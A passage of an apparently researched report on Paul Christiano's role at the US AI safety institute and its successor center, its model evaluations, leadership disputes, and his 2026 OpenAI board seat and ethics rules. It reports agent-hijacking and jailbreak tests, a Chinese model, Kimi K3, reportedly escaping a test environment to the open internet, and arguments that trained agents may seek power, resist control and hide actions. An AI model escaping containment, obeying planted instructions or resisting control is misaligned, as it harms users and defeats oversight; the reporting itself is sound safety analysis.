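| Test | Upgraded Sonnet, November | Best comparison model, November | o1, December | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
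| UK: apprentice-level hacking tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

NIST concluded that o1 was largely on a par with the earlier models but better at cryptography-related hacking challenges. In the US hacking test, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges, including every one that any comparison model had solved. That was four more than the best comparison model. Still, NIST was right to be cautious about small differences, because if two equally good models disagreed on exactly four tasks, one or the other would win all four by luck about one time in eight.

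The table also suggests how much a score could depend on the set-up. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% at improving machine-learning models in November. In December it was one of the comparison models, none of which scored above 49%. If the institute ran it again on the same challenges, as NIST's descriptions of the two tests suggest, its score fell by at least eight percentage points in a month, although the model had not changed. Chance and the testers' changes to their agents may each explain some of the drop.

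The institute was already studying problems of this kind. In October and November 2024 it joined the British and Singaporean institutes in testing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three ordinary benchmarks, one of them covering 14 languages. The testers knew that the other two were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model, but they used them anyway to learn about running a test jointly, according to NIST. Measurement laboratories have long compared their methods by measuring the same object, so this work was much closer to NIST's tradition than one would expect from the reported fears about Christiano.

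### What Christiano himself did

Commerce had appointed Christiano to design and run tests like these, so he very probably had a large part in them, but the public evidence is only general. On his website, Christiano says he was "technical lead" at the institute and then at the center. The OpenAI Foundation says he worked on evaluating frontier models, including capabilities that matter to national security, and on ways to reduce the risks. Neither source connects him with a particular model.

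The title page of the Sonnet report credits the two institutes and no individuals, and NIST's summaries refer only to the institutes' expert staff. An outsider can't tell which tests Christiano designed or whether he worked on both companies' models. The agreements are easier to attribute to Kelly, since Insurance Journal lists them among the work she oversaw as director.

Nobody can therefore check directly whether his beliefs influenced a result. If they had, the most likely sign would have been an alarming conclusion drawn from weak evidence, and neither of the two published tests contains one. They mainly found that each new model was slightly better than the last at some things, though it may not have been better at all. He could still have influenced which abilities the institute tested, although Biden's order already included hacking and biology.

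### Departures and the threat of dismissals

Most of the people above Christiano left around the time Trump returned to office. Locascio stepped down as NIST's director at the start of 2025 to run the American National Standards Institute, a private body that coordinates standards. Tabassi moved to Brookings at the end of January. Kelly left in February, after about a year as director, and wrote on LinkedIn that the institute's future was "bright". But Trump had revoked the order behind much of its work, and Insurance Journal noted that his plans for the institute were unclear.

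On 19 February Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs, which would gut the institute. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) put the number at up to about 500. Its anonymous sources said that some staff had already been told verbally, but that officials had not finally decided how many would go.

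*AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) explained that federal employees are typically on probation for their first year, and that most of the institute's staff had not finished theirs. The institute's fast hiring in 2024 had therefore left it unusually vulnerable to layoffs. Christiano may have been at risk too, since Commerce had announced his appointment only ten months earlier.

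Alexandra Reeve Givens, the head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, was among those who defended the institute. Her organisation had published the letter asking Raimondo not to let speculative risks crowd out present harms, but Givens now said the institute played a "basic, commonsense role" in coordinating work the whole industry needed. Apparently she thought it could still be useful for other purposes despite its attention to frontier models.

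Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, argued that NIST carried out policies that other people had set, so defending the dismissals as a way to speed up AI progress by removing risk-averse staff would overestimate the agency's influence. His point also applies to some of the worry about Christiano, because a technical official can influence how a test works, but it takes a president or a cabinet secretary to change the agency's purpose.

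The cuts that followed were much smaller than expected. On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15% of the number under threat. It dismissed 73 people in all, 42 of whom worked on the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. Axios (2025) reported that no technical staff were among the 73. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same totals, and both outlets relied on unnamed sources. The institute's testers seem to have kept their jobs in that round, though NIST as a whole continued to shrink.

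### The new name and Christiano's new title

On 3 June 2025 the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The center would be the industry's main government contact for testing. It would also study foreign AI systems, including possible backdoors, and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

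Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This focus was close to Christiano's original assignment, which was also about threats to national security, though it sounds like a rebuke to people who worry about AI takeover. Testing would still depend on voluntary agreements with developers. A week later NIST (2025) told its outside advisory committee that the center would stay within the agency and work with its Information Technology Laboratory.

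Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and international competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted the view that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. This second view better describes the testing of dangerous capabilities, while Carvao's better describes the government's stated reasons for it. Lutnick's list of duties does not mention safety, bias or discrimination.

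Christiano kept a leading technical role after the institute was renamed. His website says that he was technical lead at both the institute and the center, and the OpenAI Foundation describes his government experience as "spanning two administrations". By 3 June 2026, his profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, listed him as a technical adviser. His title therefore changed at some point in the year after the renaming, but no public announcement seems to give the date.

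In November 2025 Christiano's NIST staff page, *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, still listed him as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, although the institute had been renamed five months earlier. The page therefore does not show when he moved. His move may have been connected with his return to the Alignment Research Center, where he was executive director by July 2026. There is no evidence that he was demoted.

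He appears to have kept the advisory role. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) referred to it in the past tense that September, but the OpenAI Foundation, probably the better source on its own new board member, said in its announcement that he still held it.

Christiano kept his job under Trump, which is modest evidence that officials found him useful, or at least harmless. The new administration had revoked Biden's order and taken "safety" out of the institute's name, and it could easily have removed a prominent Raimondo appointee.

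### The DeepSeek evaluation

The center's best-known work of 2025 was its evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the center was to study Chinese frontier models. It compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other agencies. NIST published the results on 30 September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

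The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark, with the widest margins in software engineering and hacking. One American model did about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The center also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those using the American frontier models. NIST's summary did not give the underlying rates, and 12 times a very small risk can still be small, so this ratio is less informative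 than the jailbreak figures.

These tests covered practical security problems that a business could face the day it installed a model, so they are hard to call speculative. The presentation of the results is easier to question. In the Sonnet report, the two institutes had said that their comparisons could not reliably rank the models' capabilities. Less than a year later, a ranking was the main news, and NIST's release quoted Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates".

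Nothing in the release suggests that the scores were wrong. VentureBeat's sources had feared that a philosophical movement would damage the institute's objectivity, but by 2025 national rivalry was a much more visible source of pressure. Christiano's part in this evaluation is also undocumented, and he may no longer have been technical lead when it came out.

### Speculative risks and present harms

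The published tests focused on observable abilities, mostly those relevant to national security. Neither 2024 report was designed to measure whether a model would deceive its operators or resist their control, even though Biden's order had listed evading human control as a danger. Someone who shared Christiano's worries could reasonably have complained that the institute did too little to address them.

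The work that NIST lists for the institute and center up to spring 2026 is similarly practical. It includes NIST AI 800-1, the guidance on misuse; research on securing AI agents; advice on the statistics of benchmarks; and an agreement to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI for federal purchasing. The center also tested a newer DeepSeek model in April 2026.

The critics who feared that work on bias would suffer had a better case. The tests of Sonnet and o1, done under Biden, did not cover discrimination, arbitrary decisions on benefits or the other harms that civil society groups had described to Raimondo. The simplest explanation is that Commerce had given nobody the job of testing for discrimination. The institute had never built up much testing of that kind, so there was little to cut when the administration changed.

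Under Trump, neglecting the subject became policy. Lutnick left it out of the center's duties, and in July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove diversity and misinformation from its risk framework. Meyer reported that Britain had made a similar change that February, when it renamed its own body the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer work on bias or AI-made disinformation. Christiano had no authority over the British institute, and there is no sign that he asked for the change in Washington.

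The center still measured some misleading statements. In the DeepSeek evaluation, it counted how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones.

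## The removal of another former lab researcher in April 2026

Christiano was still working at the center in April 2026, when the Commerce Department chose another former OpenAI researcher, Collin Burns, to direct it. Burns was removed within days. He had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, according to the LinkedIn profile cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

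Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "any lawful purpose", in the words of Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The government then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the dispute went to court, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

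### Two accounts of why Burns left

The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published the Commerce Department's account on 23 April. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had picked Burns but then chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

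The Washington Post reported that the White House was behind the decision. According to MeriTalk's summary of the Post's article, Burns left because officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Representative Ro Khanna, citing the Post, later wrote in a letter that Burns was removed four days into the job.

The accounts differ on whether Burns ever started. Mitchell's article originally said that he would leave the center, but a correction withdrew that statement. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* later counted Burns as a director who had resigned. The difference may be mostly one of wording, since someone four days into a federal job could easily still be onboarding.

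The reason for Burns's removal matters more, and the Post's version still seems more likely to be right. Commerce's statement contradicts it less than it first appears to, because "a different direction" doesn't explain the change of mind and the official did not deny that the White House had stepped in. Departments rarely pick a director and replace him within days without a particular reason, and the fight with Anthropic was an obvious candidate. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reported that the White House had removed Burns, and said that people attributed this partly to its antipathy towards Anthropic. Transformer covers AI policy, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its article adds only a little support, since it came out in July and may have relied on the Post for this.

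Commerce almost certainly knew that Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was his most recent employer and appeared on his public profile. If the White House found out only after he had been chosen, the two were not communicating well. Later reporting makes this easier to believe. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised an October article in The Information, in which a White House official complained of coordination problems with Commerce. The same article said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the center six months earlier. That would have been around the time Burns left, but Reuters does not connect the invitation with him.

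The administration did use some Anthropic technology. Mitchell, citing Axios, noted that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had made available to only about 40 organisations because of its hacking ability.

### Fall's three months as director

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during the second half of Trump's first term and had held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office. He then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. MeriTalk's account of his career includes no job at an AI company.

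Fall seems to have had little influence over the most important AI decision of his time in office. In June, Commerce used export controls to block access to Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, and lifted the controls about two weeks later. Transformer reported that Fall received a briefing on what the technology could do, and that his staff appear to have tested it days before it went offline. But the decision resulted from a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and former AI adviser David Sacks.

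The center's tests may have mattered more when the government restored access. Mitchell reported in July that, according to Anthropic, the center's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This was Anthropic's own description of the results, and the company had every reason to make them sound good.

Fall resigned on 20 July. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the department gave no details of the circumstances. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. This may be true, since the department had just lost its first choice and might have asked a reliable administrator to fill in. But in April the department's spokesman had called Fall "the next Director", and the statement Mitchell quoted included no time limit.

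Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST, took over as acting head. The Senate had confirmed him in May, and he had taken his oath only three weeks before Fall left. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to NIST (2026). According to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026), his research subjects include atomic force microscopy, which maps a surface by moving a very fine probe across it. In 2024 Kaushik had hoped that the institute would employ the best measurement scientists, and one now led it, though he also had to run the rest of NIST.

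### The order to stop publishing

By the time Fall left, White House officials had also told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June. Cairncross was one of the officials, according to Gizmodo's summary. A month earlier, Commerce had taken down, without explanation, a part of its website describing agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, Transformer reported.

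An executive order of 2 June had already given an important part of the work to other agencies. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. There is good reason to keep some of these results secret, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help attackers. There is less reason to withhold the kinds of scores and methods the institute published in 2024.

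Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. In the letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise. He asked the White House to let the center continue its work alongside the other agencies and publish that work "to the extent possible". Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and that the center's tests of DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, but he did not mention Burns.

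Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August as the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China. He said many people believed that Burns had been removed because of hostility to his former employer, and he asked for the specific justification by 1 September (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

Khanna worried mainly about China. He wrote that the center had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although under Trump's own AI Action Plan it was supposed to study them and publish evaluations as appropriate. He thought it dangerous to leave the center without a permanent leader while Chinese models were improving so quickly. He cited the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet that month.

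The letter is less reliable on Fall. In one question, Khanna writes that, according to public reporting, the White House had abruptly ousted both Burns and Fall. But the articles he cites there include the Journal's report from six weeks before Fall resigned and a Transformer article that still describes Fall as the center's lead. Earlier in the letter, Khanna says that Fall resigned.

The ban on publishing was partial. On 17 July NIST released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the same month it published a joint British and American test of Kimi K3's hacking abilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Both models were Chinese, so the administration may have been mainly concerned about results for American ones. It had publicised the DeepSeek evaluation the year before.

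### The center in late 2026

In October the White House planned to have three of the center's senior officials move there and report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' summary of The Information's article. Nobody has named the officials publicly.

An Associated Press article of 8 November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said the White House arrangement was informal. Officially, the center still reported directly to NIST's director, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September.

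The anonymous sourcing is better here than for the staff revolt of 2024, because two news organisations, relying on different sources, described much the same arrangement within a month of each other. The claim about research is too broad, though, since the center published its draft guidance on uplift studies 16 days after the AP's article. The White House's restrictions seem to apply to the center's assessments of particular models.

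Critics told the AP that the White House might politicise the center's work, or that somebody might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, but the critics have the better evidence so far, because White House officials had already stopped the center from publishing assessments and the extra money had not arrived.

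The center was still very small. The AP put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer estimated $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, and put the British institute's budget at almost six times that. Both estimates imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. In September the center's careers page listed all six of its teams as "not hiring at this time".

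Transformer also found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's published reports on their newest models credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none. This suggests that the center found fewer, but companies choose what to put in those reports and may have left out flaws the center told them about.

In July, Commerce told Axios that it expected to announce a new director within weeks. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have named one, and the center's home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists no director.

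Some members of Congress wanted to give the center a stronger legal basis, including Jay Obernolte, who had signed the 2023 letter complaining about the institute's research grants. In late June the House Science Committee worked on a bill that would write the center's existing duties into law, raise its budget to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. A separate draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorize $100 million. Transformer argued that a law would help protect the center from political influence. A law would make the center harder to abolish, but the bill, as Transformer described it, would not have stopped the White House from removing Burns.

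### How the two cases compare

Both men had worked at OpenAI and had connections with Anthropic, and both reportedly faced objections before doing any work in the job. The table lists the main differences, using VentureBeat's account of the 2024 objections and the Post's account of those in 2026.

| | Christiano, 2024 | Burns, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who objected | Unnamed NIST staff and scientists | The White House |
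| On what ground | His ties to effective altruism and longtermism, and a rushed hire | His work for Anthropic |
| Who had the power to decide | Commerce, under Raimondo | The White House, over Commerce |
| The post | Head of AI safety, a technical job | Director of the whole center |
| The outcome | Commerce announced his appointment 40 days later | Out after about four days |

The objectors' power explains the different outcomes better than the merits of their objections do. NIST's scientists could threaten to resign but could not block an appointment that the Commerce Secretary supported, whereas the White House could overrule the department.

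The objection to Burns was at least based on something anyone could check, whereas the reports of Christiano's ties to effective altruism were vague. Burns's work for Anthropic could also have caused a real conflict of interest. If he had stayed, he would have been in charge of testing Anthropic's models during the export-control dispute, about two months after taking the job. People would have had good reason to doubt a favourable result from him, and if he had withdrawn from all work on Anthropic, he would have missed much of what the center did that summer.

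The most likely explanation is that the White House did not want someone from a company it was fighting to lead the government's AI testing. A general worry about conflicts of interest does not seem to have been the reason. That worry would also have covered Burns's time at OpenAI, which neither MeriTalk's summary of the Post nor Commerce's statement mentions as a problem. Christiano also kept his role at the center, even though he had sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board.

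Nobody seems to have raised Kaushik's objection about method against Burns in 2026, or to have objected to his beliefs about AI. It is also unclear what NIST's scientists thought of him. Some of those who disliked Christiano's appointment might have objected to Burns too, and others might have been angrier about the White House's interference.

The main limit on comparing Christiano with Burns is that they held different posts. A director speaks for the government and deals with companies for it, so a president has a legitimate interest in who holds the job, even if this president acted on that interest badly. The case for leaving a technical scientist in place is much stronger. The fact that Christiano kept his job under Trump therefore doesn't show that he would have been acceptable as director, and Burns might have kept a lower-profile job testing models.

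There is also no way to know what would have happened if Biden's White House, which publicly welcomed the institute's new team, had objected to Christiano instead.

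## The OpenAI board seat of September 2026 and conflicts of interest

On 9 September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. The foundation also made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. Five months earlier, the White House had reportedly forced out Burns over his past work for Anthropic. Christiano was apparently still advising the center when he took these roles at OpenAI, whose models the center tested.

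The seat gave him more formal power over OpenAI's models than he had in government, where he could test a model but not stop its release. Readers discussed the details under *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, a copy of his announcement on the forum LessWrong. The foundation owns about 26% of the company's shares and can appoint or replace all of its directors. Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. One reader objected that most of the danger comes from training models and using them internally, which halting a release would not prevent.

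Christiano has only one vote on the committee, which had four members in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Its chair, Zico Kolter, could attend every meeting of the company's board and see the information the board received about safety decisions. Christiano's observer seat presumably gives him similar access.

OpenAI said in a footnote to its announcement that Christiano, as an adviser to the center, would recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. He almost certainly still held the advisory post on 9 September. His own website listed it in July, as did his MATS profile in August, and he would not have needed to promise recusal if he had already left. Axios' use of the past tense suggested that he had left, but its account was also imprecise in making him a director of both boards. It is less clear whether he still held the post in December, since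 ABC News carried a report in November that the center had lost staff.

### What he gave up in 2024

Christiano had dealt with an earlier conflict by resigning from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic had named him one of the trust's first five members. Members have no financial interest in Anthropic, so that they can weigh the public's interests against those of its stockholders. He stepped down in April 2024, and Anthropic gave his new government job as the reason. He told TIME he had resigned before starting it.

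In late May 2024 the trust could elect only one of Anthropic's five directors, though it was due to elect a majority from that November. Resigning was still the right decision, because a man who helped choose Anthropic's directors could hardly have run a credible test of its safeguards.

It is harder to date when his other roles ended. METR calls him a former adviser and board member but does not say when he left. Longterm Wiki's *Personnel*, an automated check of biographical claims, reports that METR, in its notice about separating from ARC, gave the institute job as the reason he was not involved. This is weak evidence that he left in 2024.

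Christiano gave up the leadership of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the theoretical research group he had founded, and later took it back. In December 2025, MATS's profile of Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, listed him as ARC's executive director. Christiano's MATS profile still said in June 2026 that he had "previously" run ARC, but by July he was its executive director again. ARC also lists him as its president and one of its three board members. When he announced his return, he wrote that he was working at the federal center one day a week as a special government employee, a legal category with lighter ethics rules.

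### The federal rules

The strictest rule, section 208 of the federal criminal code, makes it a crime for officials to take a substantial personal part in a particular government matter if they know it would affect their own finances. The finances of a spouse or minor child count as the official's own, as do those of any organisation that the official serves, or is negotiating to serve, as a director, trustee or employee, even without pay. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the offence was wilful. An agency can waive the rule if the interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the official's work.

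Section 208 has applied to Christiano since he joined the government. From 9 September it barred him from matters that would affect the OpenAI Foundation's finances, which depend heavily on its stake in the company. It should also have kept him away from OpenAI matters while he was negotiating for the seat. Neither he nor OpenAI appears to have said when those talks began or when he first recused himself.

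OpenAI's unusual structure does not remove the conflict. The company's directors must consider only its mission in safety and security decisions, which Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that has followed the restructuring, considers the most important concession to the attorneys general. That may reduce the commercial pressure on the directors, but whether the federal statute applies depends on the foundation's financial interest, regardless of what its directors consider.

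A separate regulation on impartiality covers past ties. Officials should not normally work on a matter involving an organisation they have served within the past year if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. Breaking this rule can lead to discipline but is not in itself a crime. The agency can let the official take part if its need for them outweighs the doubt about their impartiality.

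In 2024 this regulation mattered more for Anthropic than for OpenAI, which Christiano had left three years earlier. He had been off Anthropic's trust for only about six months when the institute tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A lawyer could argue that he had served the trust and not the company, though many reasonable people would see little difference. He may have stayed out of that test, or NIST may have authorised him to take part, but there seems to be no public record of either.

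Biden's political appointees also had to pledge that for two years they would avoid matters involving their former employers and clients. VentureBeat described Christiano's post as non-political, so the pledge probably did not apply to him.

The special government employee category lets agencies use experts who keep their outside jobs. They may work for the government for up to 130 days in any 365, and one day a week comes to about 52. Ordinary officials may not take outside pay for their government work and generally may not represent others before the government. The ban on outside pay does not apply to special employees. They may also represent others, except in matters involving specific parties that they have worked on themselves or, if they have served more than 60 days in the past year, that are pending at their own agency.

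Section 208 and the impartiality rule still apply to special government employees. The lighter rules made it easier for Christiano to run ARC while advising the center, but did not excuse him from recusing himself from matters involving OpenAI. He was a special government employee by the summer of 2026. Whether he was one in 2024 is not public, though a post as head of AI safety sounds full-time.

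He probably could not have taken the board seat while he held that earlier post. Federal rules forbid officials from taking outside work that would force them to withdraw from matters so central to their jobs that they could no longer do those jobs properly. A head of AI safety would clearly break this rule if outside work kept him from testing models, but a part-time adviser might not, depending on his other duties at the center.

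### What the recusal left him able to do

The recusal covers other companies' models as well as OpenAI's, which is sensible because a bad result for Anthropic or Google could help OpenAI. It is also very broad for someone advising a body whose main work is evaluating models.

Christiano can no longer design and run tests, one of the duties NIST originally gave him. Whether he can still help with guidance on testing depends on what OpenAI meant by "all model evaluations". He could still have advised on a document such as the center's November draft on uplift studies if OpenAI meant only tests of particular models, but not if it meant the whole subject.

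Guidance on reducing risks is less likely to create a conflict of interest, but it still could. Section 208 can apply to a policy aimed at a small, identifiable group of companies, and only a handful develop frontier models. If guidance on misuse would predictably cost OpenAI money, Christiano should not work on it. However, an ethics official might decide that the effect of voluntary guidance is too uncertain for Section 208 to apply.

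He could still explain to officials how a system might come to pursue the wrong goal, or suggest research on alignment. *Reflections on AISI*, an insider's account of the British institute, shows how varied technical advice can be. Its author first worked mostly on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and later spent most of the time advising research teams across the institute on subjects ranging from the statistics of evaluations to the likely pace of AI progress.

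The American center was much smaller, though, and most of its publications were about testing. Many of the questions officials would have wanted to ask in late 2026 also involved OpenAI, so Christiano's remaining job was probably small. For example, he could not have advised them about the reported attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models were involved.

Recusal also does not remove what Christiano may know from his earlier work about how the center tests models and what weaknesses it found in those of OpenAI's competitors. Federal rules forbid him to use non-public information for private benefit, but outsiders cannot easily check whether he complies. OpenAI did not announce a matching recusal from board discussions, such as those about its testing agreement with the center.

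### His reasons and his new estimates

Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it responded well to the challenge. He did not intend the move to endorse or criticise OpenAI's safety practices, and he thought the world should judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

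His argument began with AI systems that do AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate such research within 18 months, while Christiano thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Once research was automated, each improvement in training could produce more and better automated researchers, which could find further improvements. He thought this loop might overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, though he called the evidence very uncertain. If it did, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the previous nine or so years, and the result would be superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

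The second part of the argument concerned motives. Developers use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to maximize reward, and these agents might learn to seek power, resist control and hide what they had done. Christiano thought recent incidents showed that the problem was no longer only theoretical. If developers built superintelligence without much better alignment, he expected people to lose control of it permanently and thought most people could die. He believed that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require national and international coordination, but that developers could prepare for it by slowing down where necessary, sharing evidence and agreeing on safety standards.

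In a footnote he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said these figures expressed his subjective beliefs and the rough size of the problem, and did not come from a model that could produce precise or stable estimates. Taken literally, they imply a risk of about 11% over the second and third years if the first passes safely.

In 2023 Christiano had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no deadline, and in the summer of 2026 he indicated that his overall figure was still around 20–30%. His view had changed mainly on timing, since he now thought that a large part of the danger lay within three years.

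By November he sounded more worried. Speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board, he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow.

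The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turned the board member's comparison into an estimate. That reading is fair, but it is not the only one. His September estimate of 4% was already "more like" 10% than 1% in relative terms, since 4% is four times 1% and 10% is only two and a half times 4%. His estimate probably did rise, because he also cited new evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. But it may have risen by less than the change from 4% to 10% suggests.

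He also called on AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they had better security. Constantin reported that he said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. If the companies later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their methods and race ahead. He thought fixing this would take at least months, possibly six to 12, and admitted that few people shared his view.

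### Expertise and independence

Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, said that Christiano's government experience and technical judgement would strengthen oversight of the company. Kaushik had made much the same case in 2024 for Christiano's move into government. Taylor had an obvious reason to praise his own board's choice, but few people have tested frontier models for a government. A committee that can halt a release needs someone who knows how easily a reassuring test result can mislead.

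People who worry about Christiano's independence can point to an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, which he did not disclose for years. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 former employees might have signed such agreements. It named Christiano among those who had gone on to evaluation or policy jobs, and argued that it was hard to trust people bound by them to evaluate or regulate AI effectively.

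In September 2026 Christiano confirmed on LessWrong that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement, and said he had not addressed it publicly before. He disagreed with the legal and practical analysis a reader had cited. He also said he had owned no OpenAI equity when he joined NIST and still owned none, so the company could not have punished him by making his shares worthless. OpenAI had said in May 2024 that it was releasing most former employees from their promises not to criticise it, which makes it less likely that the agreement still bound him when the institute tested o1 that December. He or NIST should still have disclosed the agreement in 2024, because readers of a government test of OpenAI's model had a right to know that a senior tester had once promised not to criticise the company.

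A more familiar worry is that officials will favour a company that might later hire them, or take inside knowledge to it. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* that Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, saw possible conflicts of interest in OpenAI's hiring of Dan Driscoll. There is no sign in the published o1 results that Christiano or anyone else was lenient with OpenAI. But Driscoll had at least left the government before he joined the company.

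Some of the harshest criticism came from other people in AI safety. One commenter on LessWrong wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, to behave in "low-integrity ways". The commenter thought AI companies had captured much of the AI safety community, and took the appointment as a commitment not to discuss those companies honestly. Another commenter thought it reasonable for some people to give up speaking freely in public to influence governments and companies from the inside, as long as others stayed independent.

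Christiano's November interview counts against the prediction that he would keep quiet. Two months after joining the board, he told OpenAI and its competitors to stop work they considered essential, and described how poor OpenAI's security was. He did not say where anyone at the company stood on a pause, but directors normally keep such things private.

The scarcity of experts is a good reason to have Christiano at OpenAI or at the center, but a much weaker reason to have him at both, because his recusal kept him from the work he knew best. He could have resigned from the center, as he had from Anthropic's trust in 2024. The center would have lost at most a day a week of advice that the recusal already restricted. Its critics already feared that it might soften its findings to please the industry, and his resignation would have given them one less reason to doubt it.
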